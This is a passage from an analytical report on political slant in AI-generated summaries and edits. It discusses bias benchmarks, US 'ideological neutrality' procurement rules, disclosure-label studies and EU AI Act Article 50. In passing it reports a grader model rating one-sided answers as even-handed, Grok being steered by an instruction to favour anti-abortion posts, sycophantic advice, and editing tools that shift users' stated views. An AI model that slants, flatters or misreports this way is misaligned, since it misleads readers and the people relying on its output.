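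Models that grade political slant may agree because they learned the same assumptions, so high agreement does not show that they are right. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had three models grade role-play answers from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The graders gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of 15.5, with little disagreement. Seven of the eight models tested scored between 25 and 39. If a neutral answer scores 15.5 on this scale, between two-fifths and three-fifths of those seven models' apparent lean comes from the graders. This estimate is based on a single balanced answer, which may itself have leaned left.

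Graders can also apply the same rule differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

The tests would miss different kinds of framing. If Anthropic's test included the Mill Lane pool, a model that wrote equally good essays for closing it and for keeping it would get full marks, even if both essays called the closure a "retirement". The same model might give only the council's reasons when asked "Why is the pool closing?", and comparing two persuasive essays would not reveal that.

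OpenAI's test could flag that answer as one-sided coverage, provided the grader could identify what the model had left out. But the test excludes answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources can introduce slant. It also uses questions rather than documents, so it does not test how ChatGPT summarises a care record or edits a post. Neither company tested long conversations, and both focused on American politics.

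Grok's results differed widely between studies. It scored 96 percent on Anthropic's test, while readers in Hall's later round thought it the most left-leaning of the major models. Khetan and Khetan's graders put it furthest to the right, though not significantly right of centre. The versions may have differed, but the methods could also explain the results, since the same model could argue well for either side on request, lean left when asked an open question and take conservative positions in a role-play.

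### "Ideological neutrality" in federal contracts

The US government has made neutrality a condition for selling it language models. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), quotes the order's two principles.

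Truth-seeking requires models to be truthful, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards an ideology. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

Of this report's meanings of "neutral", this is closest to the absence of an intention to persuade. A company that deliberately slanted its model would break the rule about developers, but one whose model picked up a lean from its training text might not. Under the exception for visible judgments, xAI could argue that users had access to the instruction that made Grok more supportive of anti-abortion posts, because the company had published it, although few users could have predicted its effect.

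The memo sets no maximum level of bias and requires no particular test. Sellers must provide an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency may ask for more, including the model's standing instructions and the results of the seller's own bias tests. The memo gives one example of such a test, comparing paired prompts on political topics, which is essentially what Anthropic does. An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation.

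The rules apply to new contracts, and agencies should add them to existing ones where practicable. They do not govern what companies sell to the public. They also do not cover national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there too. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

In 2026 the departments turned the memo into contract rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its buyers in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then made some of the changes that industry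 groups wanted and set the new language to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon then issued its own guidance (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

As of December 2026, the requirement is in force and agencies are writing it into contracts, but OMB's memo lets each agency decide how much evidence of neutrality is enough. An agency that relied on reader ratings could reach a different verdict on Grok from one that relied on paired prompts.

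### Whether full neutrality is possible

Some people argue that no model could meet a strict requirement of neutrality. Put together from points that Hall, Törnberg and Schimmel and others make, the argument runs like this:

1. Every answer includes some facts and leaves out others, and puts them in some words and some order.
2. On a contested question, these choices make some conclusions easier to reach than others.
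3. No standard that all sides accept can identify the right choices.
4. Refusing to answer, or giving every side equal space, is also a choice that favours somebody.

Therefore no answer to a contested question can be neutral by everyone's standard.

It is hard to dispute that every answer involves selection, as Flusberg and colleagues say all messages do. Selection generally favours some conclusions, but the effect may be tiny. For example, swapping two facts in a long and thorough answer might not change anyone's mind.

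The claim that there is no shared standard is more open to challenge. Hall holds that contested political issues have no "ground truth", and that seems right about how much weight to give mercy or retribution. But many disputes also depend on facts, and evidence can show that an answer omits something important. Opponents of the Mill Lane closure can't reasonably object to a mention of the roof if it needs replacing. However, people also disagree about which questions the evidence has settled.

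OpenAI and Anthropic both measure refusals as a possible form of bias. Giving each side equal space requires somebody to decide which views count as sides, and it can make a fringe view look respectable. Hall recalls that when someone asked Gemini in 2024 whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done society more harm, it replied that it was up to each person to decide.

Harrison adds that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo. If a model's only answer is that reasonable people disagree, it gives nobody a reason to change the law. This applies less clearly where there is no single status quo. In the United States, for example, some states have the death penalty and others don't.

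Neutrality is also hard to measure, because testers need a neutral starting point themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel could not establish one, since any wording of a question may suggest something about the person asking it.

The usual reply is that a model can still be more or less neutral. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* judges a chatbot by how it persuades people. If users move towards Joe Biden after a conversation, that alone doesn't show bias. The shift may be legitimate if good arguments caused it, but not if the chatbot left out key information or perspectives.

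Another practical standard, which Anthropic calls the Ideological Turing Test, is whether each side would recognise and accept the model's account of its views. Hall would have models give balanced answers only where the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and state the conclusion plainly where the evidence is overwhelming. The experiment with neutral instructions also supports the reply, since adding one request made the answers seem less slanted to readers.

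The argument and the reply are compatible, because the argument is about perfect neutrality and the reply is about degrees of it. Comparisons become harder when a change makes a text better by one standard and worse by another. For example, adding the other side's reasons can make a summary more balanced but less faithful to its source, and someone then has to decide which matters more.

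## Labels, warnings and disclosure rules

Tests like Anthropic's and OpenAI's estimate a model's average behavior, which is little help to someone reading a single summary. A notice attached to the text could help more. It might disclose that AI wrote or changed the text (a disclosure label) or warn that the tool may lean to one side (a bias warning). It might also show what the AI changed or which values it applies.

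### What a notice would have to reveal

The AI search summary about the Mill Lane pool left out the engineer's case for a cheap repair. Readers would discover this omission from a label saying "Summarised by AI" only if it prompted them to open the sources. Someone who relies on the machine heuristic may instead take the label as a sign of impartiality.

A warning that the summary may be biased can prompt readers to consider the problem, but to correct for the bias they also need to know its direction and rough size. Without that information, a cautious reader might wrongly guess that the software favours protesters and end up further from the truth. A company could provide this information only if somebody had measured the bias, and a model's average bias may not hold for summaries about swimming pools.

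Showing the changes, as LinkedIn's proofreader does, suits small edits but works less well for summaries. A summary leaves out most of its source, so a complete list of omissions would be nearly as long as the source. The notice would have to list only the omissions that matter, such as the engineer's opinion. Whoever writes the notice, human or AI, would then have to decide what matters, as the summariser did.

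A statement of a model's values would have to match what the model does with a text. This is hard to guarantee, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models' stated opinions poorly predicted which way their edits leaned.

### Why disclosure raised trust in one study and lowered it in another

Experiments on disclosure labels have mostly measured trust, and their results conflict. Khatiwada and colleagues had language models rewrite political news. 180 Americans each read one of four rewritten versions, which varied in how extreme the wording was and whether the content was balanced or one-sided. Another 45 people read the original. Readers rated the article as modestly more trustworthy when told that a model had modified it, and did not find it less fair or credible.

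According to the study's flow chart, readers saw the original article when they learned about the model, after reading its version. Trust may have risen because readers could check what the model had changed, rather than because they knew about the AI. Giving some readers the AI label without the original would have separated these two explanations.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* found the opposite effect in Japan. Each of its 261 participants read four texts, such as an apology letter, a diary entry or a news report about a natural disaster, and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. AI had written all the texts, so the researchers could vary the stated percentage from 0 to 100 without changing the texts themselves.

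Authors generally seemed less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable after the disclosure. The drop was largest for social and personal writing. The paper also cites Schilke and Reimann, who found that disclosure reduced trust less among people with positive attitudes to AI.

The results most likely conflict because the Americans judged a news article, while the Japanese participants judged the person who wrote a thank-you letter. Few readers expect a news article to show that its writer cares about them, but a thank-you letter is partly meant to show effort and sincerity. Participants in Japan often explained their lower ratings by saying that the author had shown too little of either.

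The researchers also disclosed different things. The American participants learned that a model had modified an existing article, and they could now read the original. The Japanese participants learned that a machine had produced part of what they had taken for a person's own words, and they had nothing to compare it with.

Both studies seem to have disclosed the AI's involvement after people had read the text, so timing does not explain the difference. But the late disclosure limits how far the results apply to ordinary labels, which people usually see before reading. A reader who learns about the AI after forming an impression of a letter's author may feel deceived, which might not happen if they had known from the start. In the gun-regulation experiments, where readers saw the byline with the article, crediting an AI made the author seem less biased.

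None of this shows that labels help readers notice a slant. The Japanese participants' explanations concerned the author's sincerity and effort and whether AI was appropriate, not missing facts or loaded words. Lower trust also does not necessarily mean less influence, as the experiment on sycophantic advice showed. A label could therefore damage an honest writer's reputation without protecting readers from slanted text.

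More specific notices might work better. Khatiwada and colleagues describe an experiment by Spinde and colleagues in which marking biased passages helped readers understand an article's partisan slant, though this did not always change their perceptions. Khatiwada and colleagues also suggest that notices should point out missing viewpoints if framing affects readers more than emotional tone does. Their paper leaves it unclear whether it does. In the abstract, they attribute the clearest harm to extreme wording, but in the introduction they report that wording made little difference and framing made more.

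### Showing writers an AI's values

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested whether people use less of an AI's text after seeing its values. Their 149 participants, 76 from the United States and 73 from India, each wrote two short texts with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. One was about a favourite food or holiday, and the other was either about a favourite public figure or a request to their boss for two weeks' leave.

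To find the AI's "values", the researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, at least ten times each. Bar charts showed its average or most common answers on topics such as the importance of family, work and religion. Some participants saw the charts before writing, and others first answered the same questions about themselves. Another group saw their own answers next to the AI's, and a control group saw no AI values.

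The main measure, the share of the finished text that came from the AI, was 36.4 percent in the control group and 23.8 percent among people who saw the charts without first answering the questions, about a third lower. The share in the other two groups was not significantly lower than in the control group. The paper's headline figure, a 20 percent reduction, is the average for all three groups that saw the AI's values.

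| What participants saw before writing | AI's share of the text, India | AI's share of the text, United States |
|---|---|---|
| No AI values | 51.0% | 21.9% |
| AI values | 35.7% | 11.3% |
| AI values, after answering the questions themselves | 41.2% | 19.5% |
| AI values next to their own | 38.2% (probably about 48%) | 17.8% |

The paper reports 38.2 percent for the Indian participants who saw the comparison, but describes this as a 5.6 percent reduction from 51.0, which would leave about 48 percent. The 48 percent figure also fits the overall average of 20 percent better, so 38.2 is probably a misprint.

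Gao and colleagues had expected the comparison to work best because it would help people see how the AI differed from them. They suggest it may instead have made the AI seem more human and therefore more trustworthy, or that the bar charts oversimplified people's values.

The main result is also less certain than it looks, because the significance test appears to treat the 158 texts in the two groups as independent, although each of the 79 people wrote two. If the AI's shares of a person's two texts correlated above roughly 0.4, the result would miss the threshold the researchers had set.

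People who saw only the AI's values also wrote texts that were less alike than the control group's. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.46 in this group and 0.53 in the control group. But it was 0.58 among people who saw the same charts after answering the questions themselves. It is hard to see why a short questionnaire would reverse the effect, so the difference in originality may have little to do with the values.

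The charts may not have revealed any real bias. Most of GPT-4o's suggestions were neutral towards the values in the charts, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may not reflect the AI's actual values. Seeing the charts may have just reminded participants to write for themselves, particularly as the researchers had recruited them to share personal stories. Showing another group charts of invented values would test this. If those charts worked equally well, the intervention could still help encourage original writing, but it would not count as transparency.

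People who use less of an AI's text may still be influenced by it just as much. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether the suggestions changed anyone's opinions. In the autocomplete experiments, even people who accepted no suggestions moved towards the AI's position. Warnings had no reliable effect in those experiments or in Röttger and colleagues' study of political paragraphs.

### Knowledge of AI as protection

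People who know more about AI might be harder to mislead, but this may depend on what they know. Gao and colleagues found that, among participants who saw the AI's values, those more aware of AI's limitations used less of its text. Each extra point on a seven-point awareness scale was associated with a drop of about 5 percentage points in the AI's share of the text. Using AI often, or being good at recognising it in everyday technology, did not predict a lower share.

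This is only a correlation. People who know a lot about AI's faults may dislike it for other reasons, or may be confident writers who need less help. Teaching a random half of the participants about those faults before they wrote would show whether the knowledge itself makes a difference.

In the Japanese study, people with higher AI literacy reacted less negatively to learning that an author had used AI, and some appreciated it. The literacy measure included the ability to recognise and resist AI's influence on one's decisions. Their tolerance may be reasonable, because using AI to write a tutorial does not make someone untrustworthy. But a reader who sees AI as an ordinary tool may be less inclined to look for a slant in what it writes.

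A social worker who understands in general how language models work still can't tell from the words "health complications" which illnesses the original record named. She would have to open the record. Knowing that summaries often omit such details might persuade her to do so, but only if she has time.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers, who supply AI systems, to mark AI-generated or manipulated text in a form that software can detect. It also requires deployers, who use these systems professionally, to visibly label such text when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

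The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) interpret public interest broadly, to include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety and anything else that merits public debate. In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. If Harwick were in the EU, its newspaper would normally have to label an AI summary of the Mill Lane vote.

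The newspaper could leave out the label if a person had reviewed the summary or an editor had exercised control over it, and if somebody held editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or approving the text at a glance is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

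A careful editor may help readers more than a label would, because the editor can put the engineer back into the story. But the guidelines set fact-checking as the minimum and do not mention balance or omissions. The statements about the roof, the cost and the residents' opposition would pass a fact-check, so the newspaper could publish a one-sided summary without disclosing that AI wrote it. Article 50 would not prevent this, although the newspaper's professional standards might.

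The table applies the guidelines to some typical cases:

| Text | Visible label from the publisher or user | Machine-readable mark from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper's AI summary of a council decision, with no editorial review | Required | Required |
| The same summary after a proper review, with an editor responsible | Not required | Required |
| A chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked can see | Not required | Required |
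| A resident's own post, after AI has changed its style, structure and meaning | Not required | Required |
| A resident's own post, after AI has corrected the grammar | Not required | Not required |

The resident does not have to add a visible label because the duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Social media platforms that only host such posts are not deployers either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

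A machine-readable mark may be a watermark or information stored with the file, so readers won't necessarily see it. Providers must make a means of detection available, but people have to decide to use it, and few are likely to do so for an ordinary-looking paragraph about a swimming pool. Article 50 requires the information to reach people at their first exposure. For these marks, the European Commission interprets that as the moment when someone sets out to check a text's origin.

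Providers must also tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI, unless this is obvious. The guidelines exclude autocomplete from this duty. Most people presumably know that software produces autocomplete suggestions, so a notice would add little, and it would not show which views the suggestions favor.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, amended the AI Act shortly before Article 50 began to apply. It gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but did not delay the duty to label published text. Text published before 2 August needs no label, but AI-generated text created before that date and published later does. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small and medium-sized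 businesses.

A voluntary code of practice sets out steps that companies can take to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). On 8 July the Commission concluded that the code adequately covers the duties to mark and label AI content, according to the law firm Morais Leitão (*Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, 2026).

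Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way, and according to the guidelines, regulators may ask them for more information. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret Article 50 differently.

### Biased editing tools under EU law

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that an AI tool that pushes users' posts towards one side is probably legal in the EU. They consider two laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines.

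The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, but Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether those tests must cover shifts in the stance of edited text. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the large-scale spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The researchers doubt that a slight shift in the stance of edited posts would qualify. Stricter rules apply to AI systems meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote, but a tool for polishing posts has no such declared purpose.

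They also expect that the duty to label public-interest text will not apply to most platforms, and the guidelines largely support this. A platform that only hosts posts has no duty to label them, and neither does a private user who had AI rewrite one. X's "Explain this post" button is a less clear case. An explanation that only the person pressing the button can see resembles the private chatbot summary, which needs no label. One that X showed to everybody would be more like a publication. In either case, a label would reveal little, since users already know that Grok is an AI and the label would not tell them about the instruction that made Grok's explanations more supportive of anti-abortion posts.

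Tsirtsis and colleagues' description of the AI Act as not yet in force is out of date. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties in Article 50 now apply. However, the European Union has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which include tools intended to influence elections, so even a tool that clearly belonged in that category would not have to meet them yet.

The duty to add machine-readable marks is the part of Article 50 that most clearly covers editing tools, but the researchers mention it only in a footnote. The European Commission requires these marks on rewritten text if the changes to style, structure and meaning go beyond correcting grammar and minor polishing. An edit that turns opposition to gun control into support would therefore need a mark.

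Smaller shifts in stance are harder to classify. A company that promises to preserve its users' meaning may sincerely regard its edits as minor polishing and leave them unmarked. To know an edit needs a mark, the company would have to notice the change in stance, which users and companies may miss. Marking every edit would avoid this problem, but the mark would no longer distinguish changes in opinion from corrections to punctuation.

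The DSA offers more room for action than Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The researchers doubt that biased edits qualify, partly because misinformation and disinformation have to be false or misleading. But their own summary of the law lists harm to civic discourse separately, and the Commission's guidelines refer to such harm "including through disinformation", which implies it can happen in other ways. Edits that steadily push posts in one direction could arguably affect public debate even if every post were accurate.

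Tsirtsis and colleagues also say that further research must establish a causal link between biased edits and such harm. Proof of that link would strengthen a case against a platform. However, the guidelines describe the risks to assess as "actual or foreseeable", so a platform might have to examine its editing tool before anyone had proved that it changed public opinion. Regulators or judges may not accept this reading, and the researchers doubt that political conditions favour strict enforcement.

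Even a successful case under the DSA would not give individual readers the information they need to spot the framing. Article 50 does not require a company to publish the standing instructions it gives a model, although such instructions made it possible to trace Grok's bias. The American procurement memo goes further, because it lets a federal agency ask a seller for its model's instructions and bias tests.

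According to the European Commission, Article 50 does not require providers to keep a full history of a text's origin and modifications. A reader who checked a post could therefore learn that AI had edited it, but not that the AI had replaced "rules" with "protections".
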